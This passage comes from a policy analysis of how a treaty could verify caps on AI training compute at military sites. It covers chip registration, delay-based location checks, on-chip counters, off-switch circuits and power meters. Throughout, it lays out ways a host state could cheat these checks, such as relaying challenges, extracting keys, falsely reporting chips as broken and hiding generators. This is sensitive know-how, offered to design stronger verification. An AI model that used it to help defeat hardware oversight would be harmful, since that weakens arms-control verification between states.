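The draft treaty assumes that the requirement falls threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which puts many benchmarks on a common scale, estimates about sixfold. The table shows how each rate would change a cap that starts at 10^25. The chip columns give the number of chips that could perform the capped total in 90 days at peak speed.

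| Years from now | Cap at threefold a year | Chips | Cap at sixfold a year | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 1,300 | 10^25 | 1,300 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 430 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 210 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 140 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 36 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 48 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 6 |

The parties could write such a schedule into the agreement, but nobody knows the rate well enough to get it right. When Ho and colleagues checked yearly reductions more directly, a check they consider unreliable, they got figures from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for a much higher rate. One critic replied that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of computing.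 The critic pointed out that the best methods may improve slowly while the computing needed to match a particular wasteful model falls very fast. A military trying to equal a rival's existing model would benefit from the faster rate.

Erosion may also be slower under a low cap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits much of the past gain to a few changes, above all the switch in 2017–2018 to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over the older design grows with scale, so small runs may have gained less than the estimates for large ones suggest. But gains that come from a few big changes are hard to plan for. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed 7.2-fold, about two years of progress at the threefold rate.

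Some proposed caps already appear too high, based on Anthropic's latest figures. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' abilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier. At 40% use, the 10,000 chips in the sample report would perform 10^26 operations in about 290 days. A host with methods as good as Anthropic's could therefore train such a model at one mid-sized site in that time without exceeding a cap of 10^27.

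*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, called the figure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying computing, and added that the figure includes the later stages of training. Another user replied that the statement covers most but not all of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have needed more computing. Kaplan still describes computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If he is right, a low cap would also slow a host's search for better methods at its excluded sites.

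The draft treaty addresses this by banning research that would greatly reduce the computing needed, but a total would not show whether researchers at an excluded site obeyed. Baker and colleagues think that no fixed amount of computing can hold back violations indefinitely. They see verification as a way to give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. A falling cap also makes hidden sites a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten find that data centres of about 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, but smaller ones are much harder to detect.

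### Computing outside the main training run

A counter that adds up all computing includes what developers use after the main training run, so it has none of the gaps that Epoch AI finds in current rules. That computing covers reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns tasks such as writing code. Pretraining loss does not measure that stage.

But the same counter also includes all everyday use of finished models, which can take a lot of computing when a model reasons at length before it answers. A military whose staff relied on such a model could exceed a low cap without training anything. If negotiators raised the cap to allow this use, they would also allow a training run of the same size.

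A total also excludes work done before a model arrived. A host could train a model in a secret data centre, steal one or download a published one, then carry it into the site on a disk. The draft treaty therefore sets a stricter limit, 10^23 operations, on further training of models that existed before the agreement. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and the treaty's drafters accept that nobody can stop people from using those already published. At peak speed, 10,000 chips would reach the stricter limit in under three hours, and 16 chips in about ten weeks.

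A host could also bring in data instead of a model. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. If the larger model ran elsewhere and only its output reached the site, the site's total would include the small model's training but none of the computing that produced its training data.

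## How can the number and location of chips be attested?

A capacity ceiling is reliable only if the chip count used to calculate it is accurate. If a host state declares 600 chips but runs another 3,000 in the next hall, a ceiling based on the 600 is worthless. Counting therefore has to start at the factory that makes the chips, long before a site sends its first report.

### One key for each chip

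Advanced AI chips can already prove their identity to a distant computer, as the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out. Registration would build on this ability by recording each chip's public key, serial number and model. It would include the model because a ceiling on computing depends on how fast the chips are. Every chip needs its own key, since if a batch shared one, a single chip could impersonate all the others.

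Inspectors would have to watch registration closely. A manufacturer that colluded with the host state could register a key that exists only in software, and the host could later use that key to report a chip that isn't at the site. The manufacturer could also ship a chip without registering it, so no count would include it.

A collecting device at the excluded site would challenge each registered chip with a random number and release only the count of valid answers. The host could have a reason to inflate this count, because the verifying state stops looking for any chip that has answered from the site. A host that had moved 2,000 chips to a hidden data centre would want all of them to appear present.

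Moving chips between counts is one way to exaggerate the total. If two excluded sites count on different days and each releases only a total, staff could drive 2,000 chips from one to the other overnight, and both totals would include them. The remedy is to challenge every chip at every site at the same moment and accept only answers that arrive within seconds. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal background, similarly argues that inspectors have to come at random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can clear the site first.

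One machine holding many keys could still pass simultaneous challenges. Signing takes a tiny fraction of a second, so a laptop with a thousand extracted keys could answer for a thousand chips before the deadline. To prevent this, the random number could also set a calculation that keeps a chip fully busy. For example, a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second needs ten seconds for a task of 10^16 operations. One chip answering for two would need twenty seconds and miss a fifteen-second deadline. The site would lose ten seconds of work at each count. Even then, the test would show only that the host has enough hardware for the work, because the host could pass the tasks to unregistered chips.

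### Broken and replaced chips

A failed chip cannot sign anything. If the verifying state accepted the host's failure reports without checking them, the host could report working chips as broken and take them elsewhere. Suppose 3% of the chips at a site of 10,000 are reported as failed each year. If all 300 reports each year were false, the host would collect about 1,300 working chips in a little over four years. Running at peak speed, those chips could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in 90 days.

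The parties could close this gap by destroying dead chips at the site's gate. Host staff would bring the dead chip out, an inspector would check its serial number and watch a machine crush it, and the administrators would remove its key from the register. A replacement would have to be registered before it went in. A military might refuse to let foreigners handle hardware that has processed secret data, even for a few minutes. The verifying state could then treat every missing chip as still working and count it towards the cap, which would give the host a reason to hand over its dead chips.

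Switched-off chips also don't respond, so a site would have to power up all its chips for each count.

### At least, but never at most

If *n* registered chips give valid answers, and nobody has extracted or invented a key, the signatures prove that at least *n* chips exist. They cannot show that there are no others, because an unregistered chip has no key to challenge and so is never counted. In the Minuteman scheme, the Soviet Union knew that there were 1,000 silos and would have noticed a missing answer, but nobody outside a military data centre knows how many chips it could be hiding.

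Verifying a cap requires evidence that there are no additional chips, which the chips themselves cannot supply. Production records are one source. If a state has made or bought *P* chips, and inspectors have counted *E* of them in open facilities, then at most *P* − *E* can be at its excluded sites. For example, if a state has 100,000 chips and 90,000 are in inspected civilian centres, its excluded sites can hold at most 10,000. If 9,400 chips respond from those sites, the verifying state can ask about the other 600, which may be broken, switched off or in a hidden building. But if 5,000 chips never entered the records, *P* is too low by 5,000, and no response from the site will reveal the error.

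The other source is a closed perimeter. If inspectors know how many chips a building held on one day, and guards from both sides log every chip that enters or leaves, they can calculate the current number. This works best for a new building that inspectors can walk through while it is empty. At an existing base, the starting number is the host's own claim. The perimeter also burdens the military heavily, because a server with eight AI chips fits easily into a van, so the guards would have to search almost every vehicle.

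Factory records and checks at the gate give better protection together than either does alone, since a secret chip would have to evade both. For AI chips in general, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly recommends first locating the chips, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring factories, and then continuing to monitor them. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while chips that attest to their own location would probably need better protection against tampering.

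### How many chips are unaccounted for?

Public data on who owns AI chips fall well short of what attestation would need. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of frontier AI chips worldwide at 20.2 million, using estimates based on public sources. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attribute another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. One in a thousand of these would be 3,360 chips, enough for a run of 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40% of peak speed.

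Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. The same research has traced only 15% of the world's frontier chips, or about 3 million, to specific buildings. The search covered only large facilities and used only public information, so governments with access to sales records and customs files would do better.

Sales records may not match the chips actually installed at a site. Epoch AI's analysis of chip smuggling cites Bloomberg reporting which suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. Sales records alone would have placed all the imported chips in Malaysia.

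Tracking new chips is much easier, because so few companies can make them. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier chips need, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten would follow every chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, and halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. They think this would work today, since nobody could hide a factory capable of making frontier chips. But they consider only technical feasibility, not sovereignty. A state with its own chip factories would hold the production records that its rivals need.

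### Measuring distance by delay

A valid signature does not show where a chip is, because a random number can be sent over a network to a chip anywhere in the world and the signed answer sent back. Satellite navigation does not solve this problem, because its signals often fail to get through the walls of a data centre and a host can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

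Most proposals measure delay instead. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × reply time / 2

The division by two accounts for the signal's trip out and back. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond in vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. A reply within 1 millisecond therefore means the key holder is within 150 km of the landmark if the signal travelled at its vacuum speed, or within about 100 km if it went through fibre.

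| Reply time | Limit in vacuum | Limit in fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 15 km | 10 km |
| 0.67 ms | 100 km | 67 km |
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 133 ms | 20,000 km (anywhere on Earth) | 13,300 km |

A cautious verifying state would use the vacuum column, because the host controls the last stretch of the route and could replace the fibre with a radio link, whose signals travel almost as fast as light in vacuum. A circle with a radius of 150 km covers about 71,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of the Republic of Ireland.

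In practice, the distance limits are looser. Cables take detours and routers delay messages, so a chip that really is 50 km away might take a full millisecond to reply. The time a chip spends signing also counts, and each tenth of a millisecond adds 15 km to the limit. The verifying state can't safely subtract the signing time, because a host with an extracted key could sign on a faster computer.

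A host can add delay to a chip's reply but cannot remove it, so it can make the chip look further from a landmark than it is, but not nearer. A quick reply therefore proves that the key is close to the landmark, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A landmark close to the buyer can show that the chip is not much further away, without finding its exact position or seeing any of the data it processes. Each reply time limits the chip to a circle around the landmark, so with several landmarks the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

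### Relays and extracted keys

Without a time limit, the host could defeat the landmark's check with a simple relay. A computer at the declared site would forward each challenge to a chip somewhere else and return that chip's genuine signature. A relay to a chip 1,000 km away adds at least 6.7 milliseconds, so a limit of 1 millisecond exposes it. But chips in a secret hall 30 km away could answer within the limit and appear to be at the declared site.

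Timing checks fail if someone extracts a chip's key, because a laptop beside the landmark can then sign immediately while the chip itself works in another country. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising a chip by its physical traits instead of a stored key. Their proof of concept re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. Inspectors would have to take the fingerprints before the chips entered the site, and the tests don't show whether ten thousand chips of the same model would remain distinguishable after years of hard use.

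*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) addresses the relay problem by adding a second signature. A trusted execution environment's attestation shows that a genuine processor is running particular software, but not where the processor is. An operator can therefore show a customer a valid attestation while running the work on a machine at home, where physical attacks on the hardware are possible, some with equipment that costs less than $1,000.

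The design uses the Trusted Platform Module, a security component on the server that records which software the machine loads at startup. The data centre's owner issues the certificate for this component. A customer receives one statement from the processor, backed by its manufacturer, and another from the module, backed by the data centre's owner. Both statements include measurements of the same software, and the customer checks that these measurements match. The check fails if an operator combines a processor's statement from one machine with a module's statement from another. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google's cloud with Intel processors, not AI chips, and found the slowdown small enough for practical use.

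The scheme relies on the data centre's owner being a disinterested third party. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and revenue from tampering with its own machines than it could gain. At an excluded site, the owner is the host state, which the verifying state suspects. A joint inspectorate could instead issue the certificates before the servers were installed. That would tie each chip to a known server, but the host could still move the server or open it.

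### CSET's assessment

The most thorough recent assessment of location methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. In it, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen examine whether these methods could help the United States enforce its export controls, comparing them on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They find physical inspections and pings from landmarks the most feasible. They judge pings more robust than inventory software, video inspections, or having owners mail chips in for checking. They also judge pings cheaper than physical inspections in the long run as the number of chips grows.

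They recommend a central ping system, with inspectors following up on suspicious results. Regulators would at first let companies choose their own methods, and could require a particular one after a testing period. One body would be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after it has changed owners several times. A certified third party would run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest.

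*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET is more cautious, expecting a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and warning that the method's shortcomings have had too little attention. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which takes the figure from another outlet, CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Pings could not reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres, and they would not show who was using a chip.

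Export enforcement can tolerate these weaknesses because a late or missing reply still gives investigators a lead, and smugglers have to spend money on evasion. The weaknesses are more serious at an excluded site, where inspectors cannot go in to follow up the lead.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some form of location check for exported AI chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, after reports of large-scale smuggling to China. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding a detailed version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), to the annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips that companies export or transfer abroad.

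The text allows any mechanism that gives the department enough confidence, such as regular on-site audits, pings from a trusted landmark, or a reliable company's statement that it can account for all its chips. A company could vouch for its chips only if it controlled their operation, repair and disposal, so that broken chips would also be accounted for. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, similar to the register that an AI agreement would need. The text does not direct the department to require kill switches, or any location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

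Huizenga's version contains no explicit exemption for government or military users. It allows the department to vary the requirements by region and recipient, and to waive them under certain conditions, including a finding that they conflict with national security. It explicitly does not direct the department to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. The Pentagon's domestic data centres would therefore stay outside the system, while a foreign ministry that bought American chips could fall under it. An agreement between rivals could hardly work on those terms, because each side would expect the other's military to report too.

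By July 2026, the Act was due to go into the Senate's version of the defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, also backed it on 3 December, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill, and negotiators had not released its final text, which may differ from the June version.

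### Nvidia and its trade association

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, recalls Nvidia taking a different view in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes his account of the company's reaction in technical discussions: "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia's staff never put it in writing, and the company did not respond when asked to confirm it.

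Foster wants the bill to pass and so is an interested party, but Nvidia's later conduct supports the account. On 30 November the company said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a free tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. The tool uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). It covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the world's frontier chips. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Voltgrid News.

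Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that large numbers of chips can't be tracked in real time because they sit in servers inside other people's opaque infrastructure. That objection is weaker for a single site with a known owner. The criticism that the method is "untested" is harder to dismiss, because Nvidia's customers have a reason to cooperate if they want to keep buying chips, while a host state could spend years working out how to deceive a landmark.

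### Behind an air gap

An excluded site would probably be air-gapped, and locating chips by measuring delay requires a live connection. If a courier took the random number in on a disk and brought the answers out, the reply would take hours, and any reply slower than about 0.13 seconds could have come from anywhere on Earth. The Chip Security Act would handle air-gapped sites through inspection, which an excluded site does not allow. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, presents on-site audits as the option that protects air-gapped data centres.

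The host could instead allow a landmark at the fence, which would be a sealed server that both sides have examined, connected to the chips by a short cable. If the chips' reply to the landmark took 0.1 milliseconds, mostly for signing, they would have to be within 15 km of it. This is useful only if the other side already knows where the site is, which is likely for a site of 10,000 chips that satellites can see. The cable would have to carry signals in both directions, and a military would want strict limits on what could cross it. The landmark could also be placed inside the building, where it would measure the delays and store the signed results for a courier to collect. The verifying state would then have to trust that nobody had moved the landmark.

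If the address is secret, the host may agree to reveal only a coarse region. The sample report gives a region 200 km across. With a landmark at its centre, a reply has to arrive within 0.67 milliseconds to prove that the chips are inside. Over fibre, a signal can travel only 67 km and back in that time, so a base near the edge would fail the test despite being inside the region. The parties could add more landmarks, but precise delays from several of them would let an analyst work out roughly where the base is. The host can prevent this by holding every reply until just before the deadline. This hides the distance, and the reply still proves that the chips are inside the region.

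Chips can also check each other's presence. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that keep checking whether their neighbours are still there: "you don't know exactly where they are, but you know they're together." At an excluded site, this could show that the chips from last quarter's count were still in one group, without revealing the address. If staff moved 2,000 of them to another building, the remaining chips would detect that they were missing. The host could still move the whole group, and the verifying state would notice only if the group left the agreed region.

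## How can operations be counted?

A chip count gives only an upper limit on the number of operations. The 10,000 chips in the sample report could have performed anywhere from zero to 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Narrowing that range requires a meter, either in the chips or on the cables around them. Engineers have proposed several, but nobody has shown that any of them works against a state that owns the building and wants to cheat.

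### Counters already on the chip

AI chips count much of their own activity so that programmers can find out why their software runs slowly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a RAND analysis which found that Nvidia's H100 has performance counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic to other chips and power use. Adapting these counters is the cheapest way to meter a chip because the circuits already exist. The manufacturer would mainly have to write new firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip's components) to add up the readings and sign the total.

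The counts are stored in registers that were designed for debugging and that firmware can access. Ansari therefore rates this as the weakest on-chip design against an adversary and would use it for domestic rules, where companies cooperate. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) finds that current commercial GPUs have no tamper-evident or trustworthy way to monitor their use.

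Clock cycles are easier to count than operations. Petrie (2024) chose them in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* because every AI chip can track them. In that design, a regulator issues signed licences, each letting one chip run for a set number of cycles, such as 10^15. For example, a chip that runs at two billion cycles a second would use up this licence in just under six days. If it also peaks at 10^15 operations a second, it can perform at most 500,000 operations per cycle, so the licence covers no more than 5 × 10^20 operations. The true number could be far lower, because the clock also ticks while the chip waits for data.

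Petrie estimated that a rough version in firmware would take three months to develop and a sturdier one six months. An attacker might still tamper with the wires that carry signals to the meter. One defence is to compare several meters, such as the different clocks on a chip. A mismatch would then have to bring a penalty for the owner, such as losing the rest of the current licence.

### A guarantee processor that keeps a log

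A guarantee processor, a separate and simpler component that both sides can examine, could count operations instead of the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes three ways to do this. The processor could read the chip's performance counters, calculate the number from the programs sent to the chip, or estimate it from the power the chip draws. The first method works only if the chip reports its counters accurately, and the second only if it runs the programs as written. Power draw is hard to fake without physical changes, but it gives a rougher figure. If the processor used all three methods, an attacker would have to falsify them consistently.

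The processor could also repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to match one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip so that it can do this. It would keep its log in its own memory, which would hold several months of records, and use a small protected memory to detect changes to the rest.

They guess that operators would accept an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and perhaps 20% with support from top leaders. Development would cost $10–100 million. If the processor were easy to fit to existing hardware, it could be deployed in two to four years. If manufacturers had to build it into their chips, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development.

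Ansari points out that one processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much it would slow a chip to pass all its data through another component. A processor on the network connection alone would also miss many operations, because a chip can work for hours on data it already holds.

### Thousands of security blocks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads the protection over the whole chip. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, each control some essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. A block works like this:

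1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero, and it refuse to do its job.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence for that random number, and the block checks the signature.
4. A valid licence adds a fixed amount to the allowance. Each operation that the block controls subtracts one.
5. At zero the block stops working until it receives another licence.

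Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits beside them.

The blocks are an off-switch, so they count down from an allowance and keep no running total. The licences could serve as the record instead. If the blocks work, an issuer who has authorised 10^21 operations on a chip knows that the chip has performed no more than that. The blocks need no secret key, so an attacker has none to extract, but without one they can't sign a reading.

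This design has serious drawbacks at an excluded site, and it cannot be added to a finished chip. With 10,000 blocks and 128-bit random numbers, each chip would send out 1.28 million unpredictable bits at every renewal, and the host could hardly tell whether they were random. A verifying state that issued the licences could also withhold them to stop a rival's military computers. The greatest technical weakness is any part of the chip that no block controls, because the host could rewrite its software to use only that part. Petrie proposes that auditors check the chip's layout for such gaps. Each block also counts only the operations that pass through it, so the designers would have to show how its count relates to the work of the whole chip.

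### Receipts that travel with the data

An agreement about individual models needs to know how many operations went into each one, which is much harder when thousands of chips share the work. Petrie and Aarne propose attaching a log, in effect a receipt, to all data that moves between chips:

1. Each chip powers off and on again to clear out old data.
2. Its guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets the chip's count to zero.
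3. Whenever the chip sends data, the processor attaches its entire log, which lists every chip that could have contributed and how many operations each had performed.
4. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own log. For chips already listed, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running tally, B would report 3,000 and A would add this to its own 2,000, making 5,000. With separate entries, A's log would list 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, giving the correct total of 3,000.

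Each log entry takes about 30 bytes, so a log of a million chips would fill roughly 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes these chips routinely exchange. A chip that sends data in a continuous stream may perform more operations after it has sent the log. The processor would have to declare a margin for these operations in advance and halt the stream if the chip exceeded it.

A host could defeat the scheme by saving a half-trained model to disk and loading it again as fresh data with no history. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could confirm that incoming data came from people, or that the system could hold all incoming data for a time. If the system stopped every run at 10^26 operations and imposed a three-month delay before a restart, a run of 10^27 would take at least 30 months. The log also misses work whose results a chip never passed on, such as failed attempts to write training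 examples.

### One counter per chip

A site total needs none of this. Every operation takes place on one chip, so adding up the chips can't count it twice. If *c* is a chip's cumulative count, the total for a quarter is

total = sum over all chips of (*c* at the end − *c* at the start).

The counters never restart between jobs, so a host cannot lower its total by saving a model and loading it again. The meter does not have to record which chips exchanged data, and nobody has to inspect what comes into the site. Failed attempts count too. At 12 bytes per chip, readings from 10,000 chips take up 120 kilobytes. If a chip breaks before its last reading, the verifying state can assume the chip ran at peak speed for the missing time.

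Even a counter this simple needs careful design. On a chip performing 10^15 operations a second, a 64-bit counter would reach its limit and restart from zero after about five hours. Counting in millions of operations would extend that to nearly 600 years. The parties also need to agree on how to count the instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, the basic step in most AI work. This instruction performs two operations, so a counter that records it as one would halve the total.

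**Number formats.** A single raw count isn't enough to apply a rule that treats 8-bit and 16-bit operations differently, such as the one in the draft treaty on superintelligence, so the chip would have to keep a separate count for each format. The mix of formats could give some indication of whether a site was training models or using them, so the collecting device should combine the counts before anything leaves the site.

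**Idle and repeated work.** Unlike a clock or an electricity meter, an operation counter does not advance while a chip is idle. Repeated calculations do raise the count, but this can only favour the verifying state.

**Power loss.** In the 2024 licensing design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its allowance, which inconveniences the owner but hides no operations. Resetting a cumulative counter to zero, however, would erase the record of operations that the verifying state wants to know about.

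The chip therefore needs memory that survives a power cut and that the host can't rewrite. One option is a row of microscopic fuses that the chip burns one at a time. Petrie guesses that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip has 100 and a working life of five years, each fuse represents about 18 days at peak speed, or 1.6 × 10^21 operations. The chip should burn each fuse before performing the operations it represents, so that a power cut can only make the count too high. If it burned the fuse afterwards, the host could cut the power on the seventeenth day every time and the chip would never record anything. Preventing deliberate attempts to turn the counter back is harder.

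### Meters on the power supply

Electricity meters don't require trusting anything on the chip. Baker and colleagues describe several places to put them. A few standard meters can measure a whole data centre, while meters on the power distribution units can measure each server. Measuring every chip would require thousands of devices, each fitted between a chip and its power supply. Finer measurement reduces the error because the power used by cooling and other equipment doesn't have to be subtracted.

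To turn energy into operations, they multiply the power *P* at each moment by the chips' efficiency *e*, in operations per joule, and add up the results over time:

operations = ∫ *P*(*t*) · *e*(*t*) d*t*.

Operations are hard to infer from energy use because efficiency changes constantly with the number format, the amount of data moved to and from memory, the clock speed, and the weather. While training Llama 3, Meta noticed that its speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. The same energy reading can therefore fit different amounts of work. At an excluded site, the verifying state has no declared workload to compare with the reading, so it would have to assume the highest amount.

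For example, if a site's chips draw 10 megawatts (10^7 joules a second) and perform at most 10^12 operations per joule, they can perform at most 10^19 operations a second, or 7.8 × 10^25 in 90 days. That equals the capacity ceiling of the sample site if each of its 10,000 chips draws a kilowatt. If the meter showed an average of 4 megawatts, the limit would fall to 3.1 × 10^25.

The calculation assumes that the verifying state knows how efficient the chips are. If the host secretly installs better ones, the same meter reading permits more work:

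| Actual operations per joule | Most operations a second at 10 MW | Most operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 (declared) | 10^19 | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| 2 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^19 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^19 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

The host may be able to get more operations from the same electricity without new chips. It could switch to 8-bit numbers, so the verifying state should base its limit on the most efficient format. The host could also slow its chips down, which uses less electricity per operation because power rises faster than clock speed. If it had twice as many chips as it declared, it could run them all slowly and do more operations with the same electricity.

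Operations could also go uncounted if a site used power that the meter missed. A hidden 1-megawatt generator could support 7.8 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, even if the site used only its declared chips. Baker and colleagues would send inspectors to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and would compare the meter readings with the cooling equipment and the heat it gives off. Where inspectors can't enter, only the heat can be observed, from outside the site.

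Idle chips also draw power, so measuring electricity is a poor way to check a low cap. An earlier example allowed a state 600 chips and 5 × 10^24 operations over nine quarterly reports. If each chip drew 100 watts while idle, the chips would use enough energy over that period for 4.2 × 10^24 operations, most of the allowance, without doing any computing.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much work a host could hide from a power meter. Its measure, β, is the largest hidden computation that a record of power use cannot rule out, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity. On Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, β was 1.16 in the worst case, so the record ruled out practically nothing. A host that matched its energy use to the declared work could hide at least 0.41 of its declared capacity. At the sample site, that would be 3.2 × 10^25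 operations, more than the reported total.

With the tightest restrictions, Kimpson and colleagues brought β down to 0.059, or about 4.6 × 10^24 operations at the same site. But those restrictions include letting the verifier rerun the declared work, which a host would be very unlikely to allow at an excluded site. Their study also concerns work hidden behind a declared workload, whereas a totals-only report declares no workload. A verifying state can avoid the trick by assuming maximum efficiency, but the resulting limit is very loose.

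A meter outside the fence is easier to inspect. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) proposes monitoring national grids to find hidden AI centres, and suggests that adding meters inside declared sites could tightly limit hidden computing there. It doesn't cover power that a site generates itself. Koopmanschap and Barten note that off-grid power makes concealment fairly easy, and that monitoring depends on the utility's cooperation. The host would usually have jurisdiction over the utility serving a military site. They also find that a steady 10-megawatt load isn't enough to identify an AI centre, since somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than that. This matters less for an excluded site, because the host has already declared it.

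### Chip-hours

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, the unit in which cloud companies usually bill their customers. Baker and colleagues would count chip-hours with electricity meters on each server and then check that the host's declared work explains nearly all of them. They calculate the explained part as

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation),

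where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on useful work. The verifying state sets this figure high, so that a host can't work more efficiently than assumed and use the spare hours for something else.

At the sample site, 10,000 chips running for 90 days make 21.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, the reported 3.1 × 10^25 operations account for about 17.2 million of those hours. The other 4.4 million would be enough for another 7.9 × 10^24 operations. But if the chips really ran at 40%, the reported operations would account for nearly all the hours, and the verifying state would be accusing an honest host. To reduce such false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a utilisation that operators can achieve in practice and helping the host to reach it.

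An excluded site does not declare its work, so the verifying state can use only the first half of the method. If the meters showed only 12 million active chip-hours, the chips could have performed at most 4.3 × 10^25 operations, well below the ceiling of 7.8 × 10^25. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a similar calculation for cloud companies, which would report each customer's operations to the US government twice a year. Where they lacked direct measurements, they could multiply billed chip-hours by a default utilisation. For an excluded site, the safe default is 100%.

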